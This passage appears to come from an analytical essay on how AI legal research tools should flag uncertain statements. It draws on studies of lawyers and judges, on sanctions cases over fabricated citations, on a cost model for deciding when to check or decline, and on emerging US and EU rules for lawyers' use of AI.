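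Practising lawyers describe similar problems. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 people with experience of public defence in the United States, where public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer. All of them stressed that a person needs to verify AI output, though 59% had not used AI at work.

One defender described a research tool that reported a split among Missouri courts over temporary insanity and cited a case for one side. The defender read the case and found that it "does not say what the AI assistant said it says". A flag about disagreement can be wrong, like any other legal statement. A lawyer who trusted the reported split might tell a client that a settled question was open.

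Another participant feared that lawyers short of time would accept AI output without checking it. Some public defenders in Louisiana have had caseloads of up to 1,000 clients. A lawyer with that caseload who sees 20 flags in a memo may agree that all 20 need attention but not have time to deal with them.

Some checks take little time, however. Several offices use AI to transcribe police body camera recordings. Defenders search the transcript for a word, then play the recording at that point to confirm what someone said. A flag on the bakery's exclusion clause could likewise link to the paragraph in each decision where the court interprets the words. Cheong and colleagues also heard that training courses often dwell on the dangers of AI without teaching lawyers what to do about them.

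### Judges and risk scores

For years, some American judges have used software-generated risk scores when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The scores estimate the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Judges' use of them shows how legal professionals respond to a machine's forecast in real cases, although the scores do not flag uncertainty in a legal argument.

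Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this research and found no sign that judges blindly follow the scores. In what they describe as the first randomised field trial, covering 1,891 cases, judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Seeing it made no significant difference to how often they released people who reoffended or imposed restrictions on people who would not have reoffended.

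A judge who follows recommendations 70% of the time might have made some of the same decisions without them, so the recommendations may have changed fewer than 70% of the decisions. When volunteers in a laboratory study predicted reoffending before and after seeing an algorithm's advice, they changed only 7% of their predictions. In Virginia, risk scores influenced judges' sentencing less over time.

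Judges often have reason to disagree with a score. The pretrial tools in one systematic review had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.73, so they often ranked defendants wrongly. Few studies report whether the scores are calibrated, so a judge can't assume that a stated risk of 20% is accurate. A judge can also know facts that the software doesn't use, and may consider deterrence or punishment as well as risk when sentencing.

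But some judges override the scores much better than others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which a subset made better decisions than the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release defendants when the case involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this was a poor predictor of misconduct. In Virginia, overrides tended to lengthen sentences for Black defendants, which the review says may reflect bias.

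An average across judges can therefore hide both good and bad overrides. Similarly, a law firm that knows only that its lawyers rejected 30% of flagged suggestions can't tell whether they rejected the right ones.

### When nobody checks: *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*

A policy on AI can fail even when nobody disputes the need to check its output. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over a lawyer's fees in Mississippi, both sides filed briefs that cited nonexistent cases. According to the *Sanctions Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, the court raised the matter itself and required all four lawyers to explain themselves in December 2025.

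Out-of-state lawyers had drafted the briefs, and each worked with a local lawyer, as the court's rules generally require. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides* (2026) reproduces the judge's account of the local lawyers' conduct. The plaintiff's local lawyer said she did not use AI, did not know her colleague had used it, and that her firm had a policy on its use. She discussed the substance of the drafts but did not check their citations. The city's local lawyer said he did not know his colleague was filing the motions that carried his signature.

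Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that on 8 June 2026 the judge took all four lawyers off the case. For two years, the two from outside Mississippi may not appear in the district.

Nothing in the published account of *Withers* suggests that the briefs contained uncertainty flags, so the case does not test them. It does show a practical obstacle to using them. A flag on the drafting lawyer's screen would not have helped the local lawyers if she had removed it when she copied the text into the brief. For a flag to reach everyone who signs a document, the drafting software has to keep it attached to the sentence until someone records having checked it.

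EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* describes the same problem in another court. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a case about Alabama's prisons, lawyers put unverified AI citations into two routine motions although their firm had rules on AI use. Both cases came to light because the checking failed, so they can't show how often such policies work.

### Missed, rushed or rejected

We can't tell from the final letter alone why the bakery's lawyer left the flagged sentence unchanged. Williams uses research on automation to explain how trust, self-confidence and a sense of risk combine to form a person's intention to rely on a tool. Whether the person acts on that intention depends on circumstances such as how close the deadline is.

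If a practitioner didn't notice a flag, a more prominent one might help. The medical experiments provide little evidence on whether practitioners notice flags, because they often make participants look at the information. The physicians in Chanda's study had to rate every citation before they could continue, so overlooking the sources can't explain why they didn't adopt much of the correct advice. Busy doctors outside an experiment might skip the sources.

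If she lacked time, a brighter flag would only make her more aware of work she could not do. She would benefit more from fewer flags, direct links to the relevant paragraphs or a colleague's help. Researchers could test this by giving lawyers the same flagged memo with different deadlines. The Japanese study could not test it because both groups had three minutes per case.

If a lawyer reads the relevant decisions and disagrees with the flag, the system should not count her response as a failure. In Nanji's study, reviewers could identify appropriate overrides because they examined patients' records as well as the clicks. A law firm could ask for a short reason when a lawyer dismisses an important flag and have a colleague review a sample. The colleague could check a reason such as "Read both decisions; our appellate court follows the one that allows lost profits", but "Noted" would not show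 how much the lawyer had read.

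## When should a system flag, answer or decline, and who decides?

The bakery's lawyer can give a reason for every flag she dismisses only if the memo has few flags, so a system has to choose which statements to flag. The choice depends on how long a check takes, how much harm a missed error would do, and how good the lawyer is at finding errors.

### When is a statement worth checking?

Suppose that checking a statement costs 1, an error that nobody catches costs k, and a lawyer who checks catches a share c of the errors. If the statement has a probability p of being wrong, leaving it unchecked costs p × k on average. Checking it costs 1, plus p × (1 − c) × k for the errors she still misses. Checking is therefore cheaper when:

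p > 1 / (k × c)

With k = 10, a lawyer who catches every error should check any statement with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. A lawyer who catches half of them should check only statements with more than a 20% chance, because each check does half as much good. She might do better to pass the statement to a colleague who knows the subject. A bakery owner who would spot one error in 20 has a threshold of 200%, which no probability can reach, so flagging statements for him to check is no use.

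The value of k can vary widely within one memo. Suppose looking up the limitation period takes ten minutes of the lawyer's time, worth $50, and a mistake would lose a claim worth $190,000 on average. Then k is 3,800, and a lawyer who catches every error when she checks should look up the period if the chance that it is wrong exceeds about 0.03%. No published calibration result comes close to supporting an error probability that low, so she should look up the period whether or not the system flags it.

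Demir knows of no estimate of k for legal research and tries three values. Each system's score is k times its wrong citations plus its unnecessary reviews. At k = 1, a cheap decision model on its own did nearly as well as any other option. At k = 5, the best choice was always a decision model combined with a text-writing one. At k = 10, the best policy for most pairs sent more than half the items to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less. A firm therefore needs at least a rough estimate of k both to choose a product and to adjust it.

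The formula leaves out any harm from checking, but in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, hedges also led some readers to reject correct answers. If checking a correct statement adds an average loss of w, because the lawyer sometimes drops a good point, the threshold rises to (1 + w) / (k × c + w). With k = 10, c = 0.5 and w = 0.5, it rises from 20% to 27%.

### When should the system decline?

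If the system declines to answer, the lawyer has to do the research herself. Suppose that counts as a loss of 4 and gives her the right answer. If k = 10 and she catches half the errors, a flagged answer has an average loss of 1 + 5p, which is more than 4 when p is above 60%. The system should answer plainly when p is below 20%, answer with a flag between 20% and 60%, and decline above that. These figures leave out the time she spends correcting the errors she finds. Including it would make declining worthwhile at a lower p.

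When a fact is missing, the system can also ask for it. *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) describes workshops in which 20 lawyers, law teachers, students and researchers considered realistic questions from the public, with seven kinds of chatbot response ranging from a refusal to a recommended course of action. These experts generally preferred responses that supplied information or helped people work out what to ask, and some wanted the chatbot to draw out the facts with follow-up questions.

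One participant thought a system could give more detailed advice to sophisticated users, such as corporate clients who know its limits. The threshold rule supports that view, because such users catch more errors. But the workshops, held in August 2023, collected opinions about sample responses and did not test how receiving such responses affected people.

### How many flags would the lawyer see?

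Suppose a longer memo for the bakery contains 40 statements, four of them wrong. A detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct statements. On average, it will flag 3.2 of the four wrong statements and 7.2 of the 36 correct ones. The lawyer sees about ten flags, about three of which mark real errors, and about one error remains among the 30 unflagged statements.

The table gives the average total cost of three ways to use this memo, counting both checks and missed errors.

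| Cost of a missed error (k) | Errors that a check catches | Check nothing | Check flagged statements | Check everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Half | 40 | 34 | 60 |
| 10 | All | 40 | 18 | 40 |
| 100 | Half | 400 | 250 | 240 |
| 100 | All | 400 | 90 | 40 |

For a preliminary memo, where a missed error costs ten times as much as a check, the flags save a skilled checker more than half the cost but a weaker one only about 14%. When a missed error costs 100 times as much as a check, as it might in a court filing, checking only the flagged statements costs more than checking everything, because about 3% of the unflagged statements are wrong.

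Improving the system that drafts the memo makes each flag less useful. If only one of the 40 statements is wrong, the same detector still raises about nine flags, and fewer than one in ten of them is correct. A lawyer who keeps finding no error behind the flags may stop checking them, as doctors do with drug alerts. A developer who improves the drafting also has to reduce the detector's false alarms.

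The imagined detector is not unusually bad. Williams points out that in the citation test by Liu and colleagues, the system that found the most errors flagged more correct citations than wrong ones. In a brief with fewer errors than the test excerpts, an even smaller share of its flags would mark real errors.

### False reassurance

A lawyer may assume that an unflagged statement is safe. Suppose a 40-statement memo contains four errors, and she would normally catch half of them by reading the whole memo carefully, leaving two. With flags, she reads only the flagged statements closely and again catches half the errors there. She misses 1.6 flagged errors and the 0.8 that the detector missed, leaving 2.4. She saves a good deal of time, but the memo is slightly worse and she probably trusts it more.

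A system can reduce this problem by distinguishing statements it has confirmed from those it has not examined. A lawyer who reads "Matches the delivery note" knows what the system compared. If a sentence has neither a confirmation nor a flag, she knows its accuracy is still her responsibility.

A confirmation has to expire when the text changes. The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* describes briefs from a Maryland firm that contained inaccurate quotations. The lawyers said they had researched the cases in Westlaw and that a closed AI system introduced the errors when they used it to edit the briefs. A "confirmed" mark added before that edit would have misled readers about the altered text.

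The firm could also check a few unflagged statements at random. In the example, a sample of five from the 30 would include the one remaining error only about one time in six. But if the firm kept the results from 100 memos, it would have 500 checked statements and a reasonable estimate of how often its unflagged text is wrong.

### What should a flag contain?

Ranking flags by the probability of error can put them in the wrong order. Suppose the memo's argument from the unanswered emails has a 60% chance of failing, but its failure would do only 5 units of harm because the bakery has other evidence that the oven was defective. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that the memo misstates the limitation period, and that this error would do 500 units of harm. The expected harms are 3 and 10 units, so the system should flag the limitation period first. The lawyer should be able to change the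 order, because the system is badly placed to judge these harms and may not know that the bakery could close if it loses.

A flag should also specify the check, since just asking the Japanese physicians whether an AI's list was reliable did not help them. "Read paragraph 14 of this decision" gives the lawyer a specific task, and a link makes it quicker. If a check takes half as long, the threshold for checking also falls by half, so more statements become worth checking.

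For important decisions, the system could ask for the lawyer's own view before showing its answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other designs in 2021, all meant to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. Their 199 participants relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when the AI simply explained its suggestions, but they gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. The participants were not lawyers, and the task was about meal ingredients. In the bakery's case, asking the lawyer for her own forecast before a settlement discussion would make sense, but asking her to guess the delivery date would waste her time.

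### The bakery's memo with three flags

A better version of the first memo might read:

> The supplier delivered the oven on 3 March 2024, and the period for suing on the sale contract is four years. The delivery note confirms the date, and the statute confirms the period. Appellate courts in this state disagree on whether the clause excluding "consequential loss" bars recovery of lost profits. **Check 1:** Read the linked paragraphs in both decisions and find out which court binds the trial judge. If the case does not settle, there is about a 60% chance of judgment for the bakery by 31 December 2028. **Check 2:** The file does not show who installed the oven. The chance is about 75% if the supplier did and 45% if the bakery's electrician did. Find the installation report before answering the settlement offer. Two months of sales records suggest lost profits of $200,000 to $280,000. **Check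 3:** The oven was out of use for five months. Ask the bakery for the other three months of records. The supplier did not answer two complaint emails. This draft covers appellate decisions in this state up to 1 October 2026, but not trial court rulings.

The memo now has three flags, each with a different cause and remedy. It gives no probability for the damages range because two months of records are too few to support one. The last line describes the search because the system cannot flag a decision it never found.

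The system deleted the argument that the supplier's silence amounted to acceptance and kept only the fact that the supplier did not reply. Flagging the argument instead would have left the lawyer to assess reasoning that adds little to the case. Deleting a weak point is sometimes better than flagging it, if the lawyer can still ask for the deleted text.

### Who should set the threshold?

According to Demir, the lawyer or firm using the tool should decide how much risk to accept, not its vendor. Different mistakes also harm different people, and the vendor pays for neither the lawyer's time nor the bakery's loss. It could make the tool flag very little because customers find flags annoying, or flag everything so that it can blame the reader when something goes wrong.

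The lawyer's interests do not fully match the bakery's either. If she works for a fixed fee, she earns nothing extra for the time she spends checking, while the bakery bears most of the loss from a missed error. She also risks a negligence claim or a court sanction, so she may be more cautious than her client about citations and less cautious about a damages estimate that nobody will trace back to her.

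A sensible arrangement would have the vendor publish the detector's performance at several thresholds and let the firm choose one for each kind of document. The lawyer could then set a stricter threshold for an important matter. But professional rules limit the firm's choice, because they already require certain checks regardless of the system's estimate.

### What the American rules require

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 comes closest to the threshold rule, because it ties the amount of checking to the tool and the task. Under the opinion, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read every remaining contract if she has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set and found them accurate. The opinion is guidance on model rules, and each state decides what binds its own lawyers.

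New York's rule, 22 NYCRR Part 161, took effect on 1 June 2026. The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) allows lawyers and people without lawyers to use AI in court papers, and courts should not require them to disclose it. The duty to check is in a model rule that each court may adopt, which requires anyone who uses AI to review the paper carefully and ensure that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". A signature certifies that the review took place.

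This certificate covers invented decisions, but it does not mention real decisions cited for the wrong point or contested questions presented as settled. Other rules forbid false statements of material fact and frivolous arguments. A statement that the exclusion clause "does not" bar recovery might satisfy the certificate and these rules and still give the court an incomplete picture.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 574* (2026) forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI. The governor approved it on 30 September, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers' Use Of Generative AI* (2026) notes that the law defines neither "delegate" nor "the practice of law", so it doesn't settle how much a lawyer may leave to a system.

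WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) explains that the statute creates two duties to check. A lawyer who uses generative AI must take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct errors in anything she uses. Separately, a lawyer responsible for a court filing must personally verify every citation in it, including those from a colleague. Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026) reads the first duty as covering AI output in general, so it would apply to the bakery's memo even if nobody filed it.

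The "reasonable steps" standard would let a lawyer in California use a system's flags to decide how thoroughly to check a damages estimate. Under the citation rule, she would still have to check every citation in a brief, including those the system had not flagged. Unlike New York, California will also require lawyers to tell the court when they have used generative AI in a document they submit, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts First-of-Its-Kind Legislation Governing Lawyer AI Use*.

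The State Bar of California has also proposed changes to its conduct rules. The first version, quoted in LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026), would have required lawyers to verify "any output" they used in representing a client. The committee narrowed this requirement after public comments. The version in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for professional judgment about all aspects of AI use but would require verification only of cited authorities. Comments on this version closed on 6 August 2026, and Demir's October paper describes the changes as not yet adopted.

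Under a proposed Texas rule, anyone who signs a court filing would confirm that they had "verified its accuracy, including that the legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) gives 1 October 2026 as the expected effective date, after a comment period, but Demir still calls the rule a proposal. The signer would vouch for the filing's legal merit only to the best of their knowledge after reasonable inquiry, whereas the promise about accuracy has no such qualification. According to an official comment, the rule is not meant to govern disputes about how to interpret existing authorities, so disagreement over the bakery's exclusion clause would fall outside it.

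These rules focus on invented and inaccurate legal authorities, the easiest errors to prove. A lawyer could follow every rule and still not know which parts of a memo are estimates.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also places duties on companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems. Article 13 requires them to give users instructions that state the system's capabilities, limits and expected accuracy, and that help users interpret its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much, and override its output. Neither article requires a flag on individual statements, though a flag could help a company satisfy both.

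The high-risk category covers AI that courts use to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. It does not cover a law firm's ordinary use of AI to advise a client, so the bakery's memo would probably fall outside it. The EU has also postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as those in courts.

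### Error rates that nobody has published

To follow Opinion 512, lawyers have to know how reliable a particular tool is at a particular task. Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, argues that they usually can't. He examined the rules, policies, reports and training materials that guide New York's lawyers and courts. Lawyers who follow this guidance have to understand a tool's limits, check its output in proportion to the task, and review documents before filing. Each of these steps requires evidence about how often the tool fails, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them.

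These correspond to p, k and c in the threshold rule. Williams finds that existing studies have measured only p, and only for a few tools at particular times. One of them, Liu and colleagues' citation test, measures how well AI systems detect certain errors, but not how many a lawyer would catch.

Williams argues that institutions have substituted procedures for evidence. They recommend written policies, training, specialist advice, small private trials and human review. One report advises legal aid organisations to establish their own error rates, although they have little money or expertise to do so. When New York's court system approves an AI tool for its staff, it is confirming that the tool is technologically safe to use, not that it is suitable for a given task. According to Williams, the New York State Bar Association's committee on AI concedes that independent studies and benchmarks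 are not available. The association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, nevertheless include a guideline on verifying AI-assisted work.

One reply is that whoever signs a document must check everything in it anyway, so error rates don't matter. Courts have said something similar. In *Malkeet Lnu v. Blanche*, lawyers filed briefs citing nonexistent cases, denied using AI and blamed typing errors. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit warned lawyers to read everything they cite, and said it was punishing these lawyers for breaching duties that apply however a lawyer prepares a document.

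The reply is convincing for citations in court filings. A lawyer can open each cited case, and a mistake can lead to sanctions, so even a small chance of error justifies checking. The reply is less convincing for the rest of a lawyer's work. If she has to repeat all the research to find a decision that the system left out, the tool may save her no time. Error rates would help her decide whether to use it for that task at all and, even if she checks everything, where to spend an extra hour.

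One weakness in Williams's argument is that he says statistical methods don't apply to a generated document, because it is a unique piece of writing, yet he also asks researchers to publish error rates for each task. Researchers can measure those rates by counting errors across many documents, as Liu and colleagues did, although the rates can't show whether a particular memo is right. Keeping the rates up to date is harder, because vendors change their models every few months and a rate measured in the spring may not apply to the product a lawyer uses in the autumn.

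His example of success comes from electronic discovery, where software searches a large collection of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. Courts have accepted such software for over a decade because people can label a sample and calculate how many relevant documents it found. The collection is fixed, the labels are affordable, and the legal standard is itself a rate. Checking whether citations exist has similar advantages, but judging the bakery's argument about the exclusion clause has none of them.

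### What legal AI products display

The products that vendors describe to the press mostly flag or display citations. According to The Daily Record, CiteSentinel flags cases and statutes that might not exist, and its makers are developing a feature to assess whether a case supports the point it is cited for. CiteCheck AI checks whether a citation exists and matches the case named. Clearbrief displays source documents beside the lawyer's text. None of these descriptions mentions flags for contested law, missing facts or weak reasoning.

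Clearbrief's founder says her product can't hallucinate because it follows fixed rules and writes no new text. That rules out one kind of error, but it can still miss a problem or flag a correct citation. The article reports no error rates for any of the three products.

When CiteSentinel's co-founder, Brent Britton, described the product to lawyer colleagues, they almost unanimously said they didn't need it for their own briefs but would use it on their opponents'. A vendor that listens to those customers will design a tool for catching mistakes in other people's briefs, which may be less useful for showing a lawyer what she still has to resolve in her own.

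The large AI companies emphasise access to sources. Engadget's *The AI industry wants models to assist in legal battles* reports that Google's Gemini Enterprise for Legal connects to outside services such as Everlaw and NetDocuments, and that Anthropic's Claude Legal Solutions has about 20 such connections. These connections make it easier for a lawyer to trace a statement to its source, but she still has to read the source. Demir cites a case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

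Anthropic also advertises a score of 90.9% on a legal reasoning benchmark for its Opus 4.7 model, but a lawyer can't use one overall score to decide which statements in a memo to check. According to Engadget, nobody has yet published an independent audit of Google's or Anthropic's legal products comparable to the 2024 test of legal research tools. Williams notes that the 2024 test found no guidance in the vendors' documentation on which uses called for caution.

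### Does the client need to see the flag?

None of these rules expressly requires a lawyer to pass an AI system's flags on to her client, but American conduct rules require her to explain a matter well enough for the client to make informed decisions. If the courts disagree about the exclusion clause, the bakery needs to know before it answers the settlement offer, regardless of whether the lawyer learned this from an AI system or a textbook. The bakery gains nothing from hearing about a flag on the limitation period if the lawyer resolves it by reading the statute.

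The client may also have a right to know that the lawyer used AI. Opinion 512 advises lawyers to consult the client when an AI tool's output will influence a significant decision, for example when they use it to evaluate the likely outcome of a lawsuit. Under the State Bar of California's proposed comment, what a lawyer must tell a client about AI depends on circumstances such as the risks, the novelty of the technology and the client's sophistication. Under either approach, the lawyer should probably tell the bakery if the 60% forecast came largely from an AI system.

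Some doubts will remain because resolving them would cost too much. The lawyer could then tell the bakery that she has not searched trial court rulings, say what a search would cost, and let the bakery set the threshold by deciding whether to pay for it.

A record of flags could help a client sue a lawyer who dismissed a warning that turned out to be right. An opponent might also try to obtain the record, since WilmerHale notes that California's new law does not settle how far legal privilege protects AI-generated material. Some firms may therefore prefer not to keep one. But without a record, they could not learn which flags were worth checking, and a lawyer who dismissed a flag for good reasons would find it harder to prove that she had them.
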